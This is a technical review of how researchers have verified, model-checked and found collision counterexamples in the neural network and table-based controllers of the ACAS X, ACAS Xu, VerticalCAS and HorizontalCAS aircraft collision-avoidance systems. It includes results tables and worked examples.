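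The crudest way to do this is to enlarge the forbidden zone. Every moment of the flight is within half a second of a check, and in that time the distance between the aircraft can change by at most 1,200 feet. So if they are more than 1,700 feet apart at every check, they are never within 500 feet of each other. This argument is valid, but the proof then fails for many harmless encounters, such as two aircraft passing 1,000 feet apart. Ten checks a second would reduce the radius to 620 feet but would take ten times the work.

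Following the motion is more efficient. Clavière and colleagues define the reachable set over a time interval as every state the system can be in at any instant during that interval. For a single flight, one can draw a straight line between the intruder's relative positions at two successive checks. The prototype's strongest advisory is a turn of 3 degrees per second. At 1,200 feet per second, such a turn bends the path less than 8 feet away from that line within one second. A margin of 8 feet around the line therefore covers every position between the two checks, whereas the cruder method needed 1,200 feet.

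### Probabilities computed on a grid

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an event by working through all the states of a probabilistic model, instead of simulating random encounters. At NASA, von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied it to ACAS X in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) and measured how much the grid matters.

They did not have access to the current version, so they rebuilt the controller from a published 2011 design. Its grid has 21 values for the intruder's relative height, spaced 100 feet apart from −1,000 to 1,000 feet, and 21 for each aircraft's vertical speed. Each encounter starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, at heights that make a collision likely, so the results are probabilities per dangerous encounter, not per flight.

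Von Essen and Giannakopoulou then calculated this controller's NMAC probability on finer grids. They did the same for a controller they had optimized on a finer grid with 41 values per variable, then simulated both without a grid. The table gives NMACs per 10,000 encounters.

| Grid for the calculation | Height step | Original controller | Finer controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 values per variable | 50 feet | 4.85 | 4.19 |
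| 101 values per speed, 201 heights | 10 feet | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| None (simulation, 95 per cent interval) | None | 2.48–2.58 | 2.06–2.16 |

For the original controller, the 50-foot grid gives a risk estimate almost twice the simulated risk, and even the 10-foot grid's estimate is about 15 per cent too high. This is likely because the grid adds randomness that real flight doesn't have. Suppose the height difference grows by a steady 10 feet per second on a grid with 100-foot steps. The model has no state at 10 feet, so each second it uses a 90 per cent chance of no change and a 10 per cent chance of a 100-foot jump. The average is right, but after 40 seconds the height difference has a standard deviation of 190 feet instead of zero.

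Here the error is on the safe side, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou caution that their results do not guarantee this in general. Two other simplifications could hide NMACs. The continuous model draws random vertical accelerations from a normal distribution, which the grid model replaces with five cases. None exceeds 5.2 feet per second squared, but the continuous model exceeds that about one time in twelve.

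The other simplification is that the model tests for an NMAC only at the instant when one aircraft is directly above the other. At a closing speed of 180 feet per second, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally for 2.8 seconds before and after that instant. If they are 200 feet apart vertically at that instant, and this gap is changing by 50 feet per second, it is only 61 feet at one end of the period, which is an NMAC that the model misses. The simulation uses the same definition, so its agreement with the finest grid doesn't show whether the model misses such cases.

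When von Essen and Giannakopoulou optimized on finer grids with the original penalties, the new controllers issued fewer alerts and had a significantly higher NMAC probability. The extra precision had allowed the optimization to improve the total score by reducing alerts. To get the safer controller in the table, they had to search for new penalties. This controller also alerted slightly less often than the original on the 41-value grid, but on the finest grid it alerted more often, 0.631 times per encounter compared with 0.625. Because changing the grid can reverse such comparisons, they recommend that designers make the final comparison in simulation.

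The assumption about the pilot matters far more than the grid. From the worst starting state, the NMAC probability is 6.92 in 10,000. If the pilot always responds immediately, it is 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* objects that the intruder in this analysis moves at random, which is implausible for a real aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues add that each version of the table would require redoing the whole calculation.

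Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, also used a model that moves in discrete time steps. They calculated the probabilities of NMACs and of undesirable sequences of advisories from every state in the model, along with the most likely path to each event. They confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system, so those observations are less likely to be products of the discretization.

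### What a finer grid costs

Halving the spacing of a grid in d dimensions multiplies the number of points by 2<sup>d</sup>. The 2011 design has 4,815,720 states, including the 40 time steps and the combinations of advisory and pilot response. Making the steps in its three continuous variables one-fifth the size raises the total to 535,756,520, or 111 times as many.

The run 13 table has six such variables. Halving every step would increase its cutpoints from 649 billion to about 39 trillion. The comparison with the safeable regions, which took eight days on a cluster, would then take well over a year, and there would still be gaps between the points.

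It helps to refine only the variable that matters most, which Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found was height. A controller with 61 heights and the original 21 values for each speed had 2.08 to 2.18 NMACs per 10,000 simulated encounters. The controller with 41 values for every variable did about as well but needs 2.6 times as many states.

The designers of ACAS X face the same limit and, as Katz and colleagues explain, use the single variable τ to keep the optimization tractable. But the advisory then depends on a good estimate of τ, and inaccurate timing was a major cause of the "do not climb" counterexample in run 13.

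### When a proof on a grid fails

A grid calculation can give a guarantee if it covers whole cells and assumes the worst case within each one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) does this for collision avoidance networks loosely inspired by ACAS X. A verification tool finds every advisory the network could issue anywhere in a cell, and the calculation uses the most dangerous one. The motion model then gives a few possible outcomes with their probabilities. Each outcome may lead to several cells, and the calculation assigns the outcome's whole probability to the most dangerous of them. The result is an upper bound on the NMAC probability in the model. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou instead divide the probability among neighbouring grid points, which gives an estimate that can be too high or too low.

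The bound can be far too high. Suppose an outcome with probability 0.3 could lead to any of ten cells, one of which touches the NMAC zone. The bound for the starting cell is then at least 0.3, even if hardly any of its states lead to an NMAC. The bounds for cells further back are computed from this one, so the error can spread.

If the bound is too high to prove safety, the controller may be dangerous or the cells may be too large. Smaller cells reduce the error, but shrinking all of them soon takes too much computation. The 2021 method therefore splits a cell only if the network could issue more than one advisory in it, and later splits further in the regions most critical to safety.

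A high bound is not a counterexample, however small the cells are. Bak and Tran round the aircraft's state to a grid before each network runs. Each time a proof failed, they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also happen without the rounding.

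## Do the proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions?

The proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks do not prevent collisions. In 2017, researchers proved for nearly all of the 45 prototype networks that the network will advise a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. In 2022, Bak and Tran connected the same networks to a simple model of two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In some of these encounters, the aircraft would have stayed well apart if the networks had advised nothing. The two results are compatible because the 2017 properties concern single advisories, and a collision depends on a sequence of them.

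### What one network computes

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction relative to the ownship's nose, the difference between the two aircraft's headings, and each aircraft's speed. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns of 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Six layers of 50 units connect the inputs to the outputs, so one network has only about 13,300 adjustable numbers.

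Each second, the controller rounds the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to one of nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, then runs the network that matches that value and the previous advisory.

Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool that searches a whole range of inputs, including those between the tested ones.

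### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Each of the 300 units computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix whether each unit's sum is positive or negative, the network becomes a linear formula that a standard algorithm, simplex, can check quickly. But 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup> possible combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

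Reluplex avoids most case splits. It looks for an input in the stated range for which the network's output breaks the property. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first doesn't require the output to equal max(0, input). Simplex finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, and Reluplex then repairs the units that don't meet this requirement. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each side of zero for a unit's input, only after it has tried to repair that unit five times.

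A toy network has one input x, two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. The property is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Ignoring the ReLUs, simplex could set both hidden outputs to 1, for a total of 2. But the first unit outputs 1 only if x = 1, and the second only if x = −1, so repairing either one breaks the other. Reluplex eventually splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least zero, the output is x, and if x is at most zero, the output is −x. Neither can exceed 1, so the property holds.

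In the real networks, each split also narrows the range of other units. After splitting on about 10 per cent of the units, Reluplex could often fix all the rest without further splits. Proving one property for 42 networks took 52,080 splits, an average of 1,240 per network. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors meant its soundness was not fully guaranteed.

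### Ten properties and 171 checks

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on one to 45 networks. "Silence" in the table means the advisory "clear of conflict".

| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder over 55,900 feet away and much slower | Score for silence at most 1,500 | 45 | Held in 41, timed out in 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Silence does not have the worst score | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 |
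| 3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 feet ahead, flying towards the ownship | Not silence | 42 | Held in all |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 feet ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not silence | 42 | Held in all |
| 5 | Intruder 250–400 feet away, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder over 12,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees off the nose | Silence | 1 | Held |
| 7 | About 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
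| 8 | Same time left, intruder behind, previous advisory weak left | Silence or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000–7,000 feet away, ahead and to the right, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Intruder over 36,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees off the nose | Silence | 1 | Held |

Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a violation and five in a timeout. The proofs and violations took about ten days of computing. These results were a large advance. Reluplex solved each of eight much simpler questions about two of the networks in under two minutes, while four general-purpose logic solvers and a commercial optimizer each solved at most three of them within four hours.

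The developers decided that the 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, issuing no advisory can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away, so in effect the property was wrong. The violation of property 8, however, was a real error, an input for which the network's output differed from the score table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

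### How the properties can hold while the aircraft collide

Property 3, which sounds most like collision avoidance, applies too late to make a difference. It covers ownship speeds of at least 980 feet per second and intruder speeds of at least 960, so the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet apart, they are within 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves an ownship flying at 980 feet per second only about 12 feet sideways. Whatever the network advises, an NMAC follows if the aircraft are already at the same altitude, and they pass each other safely if they will keep their vertical separation for another five seconds.

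Property 5 applies even later in an encounter. It concerns the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation, and it covers only states where the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, all of which are already near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

Property 4 leaves more time, because the ownship is catching up with a slower aircraft. But it applies only when both headings are exactly the same. After one second of turning, the headings differ by 1.5 or 3 degrees, and the property no longer restricts the network. A controller that turned left for one second, right for two, then left again would satisfy property 4 while flying an almost straight path into the intruder.

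The other properties that held do not show that the networks prevent collisions either. Six of the ten limit unnecessary alerts, which matters to pilots, but a system that never advised a turn would also satisfy them. The properties that require a turn cover very little of the input space. Property 3, for example, covers about one part in 40 million of each network's input range by volume.

Katz and colleagues said the properties were meant to avoid unnecessary turns, inconsistent alerts, and strong alerts when the aircraft would remain vertically separated. They did not present the properties as proof of collision avoidance. They suggested combining Reluplex with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to find out whether following the networks' advisories prevents collisions.

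Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe what such a combination would require. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advisories into clusters. They used Reluplex to prove that, in each of 125 regions around such clusters, an ACAS Xu network gives the same correct advisory for every input. For another 52 regions, they could rule out only particular wrong advisories.

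Each region becomes a contract under which every input in the region produces the same advisory. A separate contract has to describe the rest of the system, including how the aircraft responds. If both contracts hold and together imply that no NMAC occurs, the whole system is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrated combining contracts in this way on a car that brakes at a red light, not on aircraft. For ACAS Xu, the regions would have to cover every state that a flight could pass through, and the 177 regions are far from covering them all.

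### A benchmark for tools

The ten properties nevertheless became a standard test for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 186 checks, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. All seven competing tools were run on this version, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, whereas some of the original checks had taken days.

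The competition scores the verification tools rather than the safety of the networks. A tool gets ten points for either proving a property or finding a violation, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Some violations may even be good behaviour. The competition tests properties 3 and 4 on three networks that the 2017 study excluded from those properties, presumably because they handle encounters in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or longer, so giving no alert is reasonable.

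Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the open-loop question to noisy inputs in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution and calculate guaranteed limits on the probability that property 2 holds. To do this, they divide the input space into boxes, prove some entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and add up the probabilities of the boxes in each group. The probability that the property holds is between 98.5 and 100 per cent for one network and between 92.3 and 97.2 per cent for another.

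These figures are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence about safety in flight. Li and colleagues count an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the best score, whereas the original property 2 forbids it from having the worst. Under their definition, giving no alert would be unsafe for the distant, slow intruder in the original property. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which builds on the 2017 algorithm, still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique can verify real-world networks. This is true if "verify" means proving properties of a network's output.

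### Working backwards from a collision

To find out whether the networks prevent collisions, Bak and Tran added the aircraft to the analysis. Their model's assumptions favor the networks. The sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the ownship also keeps a constant speed and turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as it gets the advisory. The once-a-second checks can miss NMACs but can't produce false ones. A collision in this model is therefore caused by the controller, not by a slow pilot or a noisy sensor.

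An encounter starts with the aircraft farther apart than the networks' range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). It ends in an NMAC if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when their vertical separation reaches zero. The ownship may fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200.

Simulating forwards from every possible start would take far too long, and most encounters end harmlessly. Bak and Tran instead start with all the NMACs and calculate how the aircraft could have got there:

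1. They divide positions, speeds and headings into small cells. Before a network runs, the controller rounds the state to the centre of its cell, so the network gives the same advisory everywhere in the cell.
2. They cover every possible NMAC with such cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and counting each possible last advisory, this gives 1,267,200 starting sets.
3. For each set, they calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. This is possible because a turn at a known rate is as easy to calculate backwards as forwards.
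4. They run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep only those states where the advisory is the one that leads to the NMAC.
5. They repeat the last two steps. If no states remain, this group of NMACs cannot happen. If the chain gets back to more than 60,760 feet, they have found a complete path to an NMAC.

The rounding replaces the case splitting used in Reluplex. One run of the network is enough to check a whole cell, so the method never has to analyse the network's internal structure and would work on a network of any size.

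However, a path found this way leads to a collision under the rounded controller, and the original might behave differently. Bak and Tran therefore take a starting point from the path and simulate the encounter again using the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft collide again, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, Bak and Tran halve the size of the steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded controller is safe or finds a real collision.

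### Collisions that the networks cause

For the full range of speeds, even the coarsest steps were enough to find a path to an NMAC. The search usually found one in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and replaying such paths with the original networks also produced NMACs. The table lists the four counterexamples that Bak and Tran publish in full. Its last column is calculated from the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, assuming both fly straight.

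| Encounter | Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Final distance with the networks (feet) | Distance with no turns (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn begins as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | 493 at the closest point |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | 4,260 at the closest point |
| Intruder's angle jumps from −π to π | 111 | 390 | 471 | 75 at the closest point |
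| Fast ownship, initially at a different altitude | 964 | 1,198 | 499 | 56,100 when vertical separation ends |

The tail chase is the clearest case of a collision caused by the system. The intruder comes from behind, almost ten times as fast as the ownship, and would pass about 4,260 feet to its right. For the first seven seconds, the networks advise no turn. Then, with the intruder still more than 54,000 feet away, they advise a weak right turn, and they keep the ownship turning right until the end. After 54 seconds, it has turned almost 90 degrees and is directly in the intruder's path.

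Bak and Tran point out that the usual way of judging these systems can hide such cases. Evaluators compare the number of simulated NMACs with and without the system, so a system that prevents many and causes a few gets a good result.

The encounter with the slow intruder suggests a problem with how the intruder's direction is encoded. The networks receive it as an angle between −π and π radians (−180 and 180 degrees), measured from the ownship's nose. Both ends of this range mean directly behind the ownship, so a small change in direction there can change the input by nearly 360 degrees. The ownship has been turning weakly left for 86 seconds when the angle changes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The advisory then changes to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are in an NMAC. Bak and Tran call the jump in the angle a strong candidate for the root cause, but they did not test this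 by changing the encoding.

In the encounter with the fast ownship, the aircraft begin at different altitudes and lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. If both had flown straight, they would have passed each other and been more than nine nautical miles apart by then. Instead, the networks keep the ownship turning right for 70 seconds, until it is flying close to the intruder as their altitudes converge. The final distance is 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot limit for an NMAC.

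All four encounters involve speeds within the networks' training range, but some are unusual. In the tail chase, the ownship flies at 68 knots and the intruder at about 650. The counterexamples prove that such collisions can occur in the model, but not that they are common. The networks imitate an early prototype, so the counterexamples are not evidence of a fault in the standardized ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran did not run the original score table on the same encounters, so their results don't show how many of the faults came from the compression and how many were already in the table.

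### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran also tested whether ordinary simulation would have found these collisions. They ran 150 million random encounters at the same altitude and 150 million with changing altitude, in batches of 1.5 million, the size of the original evaluation. They drew the speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range.

At the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 17.07 NMACs on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. These rates do not estimate the risk in real traffic, which is not spread evenly over all speeds and angles.

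The simulations therefore revealed that the networks could fail, but mostly in one type of encounter. In the NMACs at the same altitude, the intruder was fast, at 997.8 feet per second on average, and the ownship slow, at 133.4. The backward search found failures far outside this pattern:

| | Most extreme NMAC in simulation | Found by backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 feet per second | 390.1 |
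| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452.3 feet per second | 881.6 |
| Fastest ownship, changing altitude | 343.0 feet per second | 964.1 |

The search shows that the networks are not always safe when the ownship flies faster than 500 feet per second, though an engineer who had only the simulations might have concluded that they are.

The original evaluation also recorded near mid-air collisions (NMACs), with a probability of about one in 10,000. But it included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, so it could not separate the effects of bad data from those of bad advice. The later model still produces collisions without any noise.

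### Where proofs succeeded

Since many of the counterexamples had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried again with only fast ownships. For ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the aircraft never collide with the rounded controller at any of the once-a-second checks. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, with steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. When they extended the search to speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found the real counterexample at 964.1 feet per second.

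The proved range is of little practical use for drones because its lower limit is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also covers only the rounded controller. The original networks could give a different advisory somewhere inside a cell, and Bak and Tran state that safety of the rounded version does not imply safety of the original. One solution is to build the rounding into the aircraft's software, so that the aircraft runs the controller covered by the proof. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, usually with a small loss in performance.

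In a much narrower test, the ownship flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder at a fixed 185. The rounded controller was safe in all 38,400 cases, and the proof took about a minute.

Clavière and colleagues had analysed the original networks without rounding and in continuous time, using their model, in which the aircraft share an altitude and fly at fixed speeds. They worked forwards from the moment the intruder comes within 8,000 feet. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 small sets, and split a set further when they could not prove it safe. After 12 days of computing, they had proved that 90.3 per cent of the starting states lead to no NMAC.

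The other 9.7 per cent of starts may or may not be dangerous, because the method over-approximates and produces no counterexamples. Some of them may leave too little time to turn away, since two aircraft closing head-on at 1,300 feet per second go from 8,000 feet apart to 500 in less than six seconds. The method proved only about 75 per cent of starts safe when the intruder approached diagonally from the front left or front right, compared with between 85 and 100 per cent for all other directions.

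## Why was one family of neural controllers proved safe and then unsafe?

The proofs and the counterexamples concern different networks and different questions. Researchers have trained several sets of networks to imitate VerticalCAS, the open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS Xa. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved one set safe against intruders in level flight. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) examined a larger set, also with level intruders. They checked eight previous advisories and found that the networks could give unsafe advisories after six of them. None of these studies ran both analyses on the same networks.

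### Following every reachable cell

Julian and Kochenderfer divide all encounters into 653,600 cells. Each cell covers a range of relative height, a range of ownship vertical speed, and one second of the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The verification tool ReluVal finds every advisory that each network could issue anywhere in each cell. If it finds two, the analysis assumes the network could issue either one at any point in the cell. The whole check took 5.5 hours of processor time.

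The analysis then moves each cell forward by one second under each possible advisory, and marks every cell that the result touches. Separate ranges for height and vertical speed would let in impossible combinations of the two, and a third bound removes many of them. If h is the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's vertical speed and a its acceleration, one second of flight gives

h′ = h − v − ½a and v′ = v + a, so 2h′ + v′ = 2h − v

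The acceleration cancels out, so the limits on 2h′ + v′ depend only on the starting cell, however the pilot flies.

The calculation begins with every cell that has 40 seconds left. Each step adds the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, because an intruder could come into range late from above or below. When the time reaches zero, no reachable cell may lie within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude. The calculation continues past zero because an intruder with the same speed and direction as the ownship could stay close indefinitely. The set of reachable cells stopped changing at 29 seconds past zero and contained no NMAC, so the proof has no time limit.

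### How much freedom the pilot has

The score table behind the networks is based on probabilities, so it can allow a small chance of an NMAC to avoid an alert. A safety proof can't allow any such chance, so Julian and Kochenderfer began with a narrower pilot model than the one used to compute the table. In that model, an ordinary climb or descent advisory produces an acceleration of exactly 12.2 feet per second squared, and a strengthened one produces 13.4. With no advisory, the pilot may accelerate by up to 3 in either direction. They then widened all these limits by the same amount, called the slack, until the proof failed.

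| Slack (feet per second squared) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation ends (feet) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

At a slack of 5, the proof succeeds with a margin of one foot. It fails at a slack of 6, but that failure may be a false alarm caused by over-approximation, so it does not show that the networks are unsafe.

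A slack of 5 lets a pilot who gets a climb advisory accelerate at anything from 7.2 to 17.2 feet per second squared, a wider range than the table's own model allows (8.33 to 16.2). For "clear of conflict", when the system is silent, the proof covers accelerations only up to 8, while the table's model allows up to 10.7. The proof therefore leaves out some of the pilots the table was built for.

Earlier that year, Julian and Kochenderfer had used the same method to prove a smaller set of VerticalCAS networks safe (*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, 2019). They assumed that the pilot would respond to advisories with between a quarter and a third of the acceleration of gravity. The proof failed when they raised the upper limit to half.

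### A late pilot and a controller that keeps reversing

To model a delay of up to three seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any advisory from the past three seconds. This is harsher than a steady three-second lag, because the modeled pilot can follow a different old advisory each second. Near midair collisions became reachable even with no slack.

The earlier Julian and Kochenderfer paper explains how. Suppose the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the network advises a descent. The pilot is still following an older climb advisory and passes through the intruder's altitude. Because the ownship is now above the intruder, the network switches its advisory to a climb, but by then the pilot is following the old descent advisory and sinks back. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

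Both papers remedy this with a rule outside the networks. If a network would reverse direction a second time, the system keeps the previous advisory. The analysis then has to track the number of reversals as well as the cell, and it finds no reachable NMAC. This proves the networks safe only in combination with the rule, and in the later paper only with zero slack in the pilot's acceleration. The rule has little downside in this model because the intruder flies level, but an intruder that changed course might make a second reversal necessary.

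### HorizontalCAS and a twentieth of the distance

The proof for HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, is much more fragile. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, about 118 and 110 knots. The first proof also assumes that an advised turn is exactly 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second, that an ownship with no advisory flies perfectly straight, and that the intruder never turns. Under these conditions, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart once they have lost vertical separation.

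A slight increase in the slack made an NMAC reachable, despite what looks like a comfortable margin. Julian and Kochenderfer then computed a new table with a lower penalty for alerting and trained new networks on it. The new networks alert more often, and the method proved them safe with a slack of 0.2 degrees per second. At that rate an aircraft takes half an hour to fly a full circle, while the model used to compute the table allows the intruder to turn five times as fast. The method could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because an intruder as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it into an NMAC.

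Julian and Kochenderfer also tried position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder, which at 10,000 feet is 500 feet, the radius of the NMAC zone. To include the error, they enlarged each cell before checking which advisories the networks could issue in it. ReluVal took about a hundred times longer, and the proof failed. In many of the enlarged cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so in the model they could keep reversing until the aircraft met. Penalizing reversals might solve this, as it did for the late pilot, but they only suggest it. In their introduction, they mention sensor error among the uncertainties that the method can include and prove safe, but this experiment doesn't show that it can do so for sensor error.

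### Testing one advisory at a time

The first counterexamples came out in the same month as the first proof, and some of the same people worked on both. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used larger networks, with six layers of 45 units, and checked individual states rather than whole encounters. They used the "safeable" condition of Jeannin and colleagues to look for any state in which no later advisory was sure to correct the network's choice, but a different choice would have been safeable.

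The boundaries of the safeable regions are curves, but Reluplex accepts only straight lines, so the team replaced each curve with short line segments and cut the search area into thin slices. Of the 42,032 slices, 3,957 (9.4 per cent) contained a counterexample. In about two thirds of these, the network's output was "clear of conflict".

The straight-line segments do not seem to cause the counterexamples. For one network, the team varied the segments' length between 0.125 and 2 seconds and placed them on either side of the curve, and found 1,476 counterexamples every time. The main test used different slices and found only 456 for the same network, so the totals are a poor measure of how much of the airspace is affected.

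Many counterexamples arise because no network could switch between advisories at exactly the required point. Suppose that, late in an encounter, only a descent is safeable if the intruder is above a certain height, and only a climb is safeable if it is below. A network that approximates a table will switch from one advisory to the other slightly too high or too low, which leaves a thin strip of counterexamples. Julian and colleagues therefore proposed testing only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. Other counterexamples are more serious. In one group, the intruder is close in altitude and a collision is imminent, but the network gives no advisory.

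### From a proved envelope to a question about a network

Teuber and colleagues returned to the theorem Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. The theorem's model of the controller is a control envelope, which permits many choices but rules out the dangerous ones. Teuber and colleagues' 2024 method, VerSAILLE, uses two formulas to turn this envelope into a condition to check on a neural network.

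The first is the invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every round of advice and motion. Here it says, roughly, that the advisory now in force would avoid an NMAC if the pilot kept following it. The second is the monitor formula, which compares the current state with the advisory the controller has just chosen, and is true only if the envelope permits that choice. A verification tool then looks for an input that satisfies

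invariant ∧ ¬monitor

If there is none, the invariant implies the monitor formula for every input, and the network never makes a choice that the envelope forbids.

Safety for unlimited time follows by induction. The encounter starts inside the invariant, so the envelope permits the network's first advisory. The theorem shows that after any permitted advisory, and any motion allowed by the model, the encounter is still inside the invariant. The same argument applies to every later advisory. The tool only has to check single outputs of the network, because the theorem covers the aircraft's motion.

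These formulas contain products of variables and many nested alternatives, and existing network verifiers can handle neither. A second method, Mosaic, replaces the curves with straight-line approximations and divides the inputs into non-overlapping pieces, with one query for each piece. For one of the networks, naively expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion cases, but Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

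When the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic checks whether the approximation caused it. Around any given input, a ReLU network behaves as a single linear function, so Mosaic can replace the network with that function and test the original, curved condition exactly. This makes the method complete. When the previous advisory was "do not climb", the approximation alone produced false counterexamples, and only the exact check showed that the network was safe.

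### Two networks pass and six fail

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 |
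| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 |

Each region is a piece of the input space in which the network behaves as one linear function. The regions vary greatly in size, so a network with ten times as many is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. But the list is complete, which makes it useful for retraining.

The two passes also do not prove a whole encounter safe, because the induction requires every network that could take part to pass. After "do not climb", for example, the network may advise a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. One second later, the network for that previous advisory takes over, and it has 34,658 counterexample regions. The table also has no row for "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, which is how an encounter normally begins. Teuber and colleagues also ran a non-exhaustive search with intruders that climb or descend, and found counterexamples after "do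 not climb" and "do not descend" too.

In the main text's example, the ownship is following an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute when the network reverses the advisory to a strengthened descent. An NMAC follows six seconds later. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ownship is climbing at 25 feet per second, the intruder is flying level 40 feet below it, and they will lose horizontal separation in six seconds. Continuing to climb would widen the vertical gap to 190 feet. If the pilot instead obeys the reversal, accelerating downward at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the ownship rises another 29 feet, then descends, and after six seconds is less than 10 feet from the intruder's altitude.

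### Why the verdicts differ

| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Julian and colleagues | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each network | 5 layers of 25 units | 6 layers of 45 | 6 layers of 45 |
| What counts as a failure | A sequence of advisories reaches an NMAC | One advisory leaves no sure way out, though another would | One advisory could cause an NMAC if the pilot kept following it |
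| "Clear of conflict" | Included | Included | Ignored |
| Pilot's acceleration after "climb" (feet per second squared) | 12.2, plus or minus up to 5 | At least 8.05 | At least 8.05 |
| Starting states | 40 seconds left, vertical speed up to 2,500 feet per minute | Any state with a safeable advisory, up to 6,000 feet per minute | Any state where the previous advisory is still safe, 6 to 40 seconds left, up to 6,000 feet per minute |

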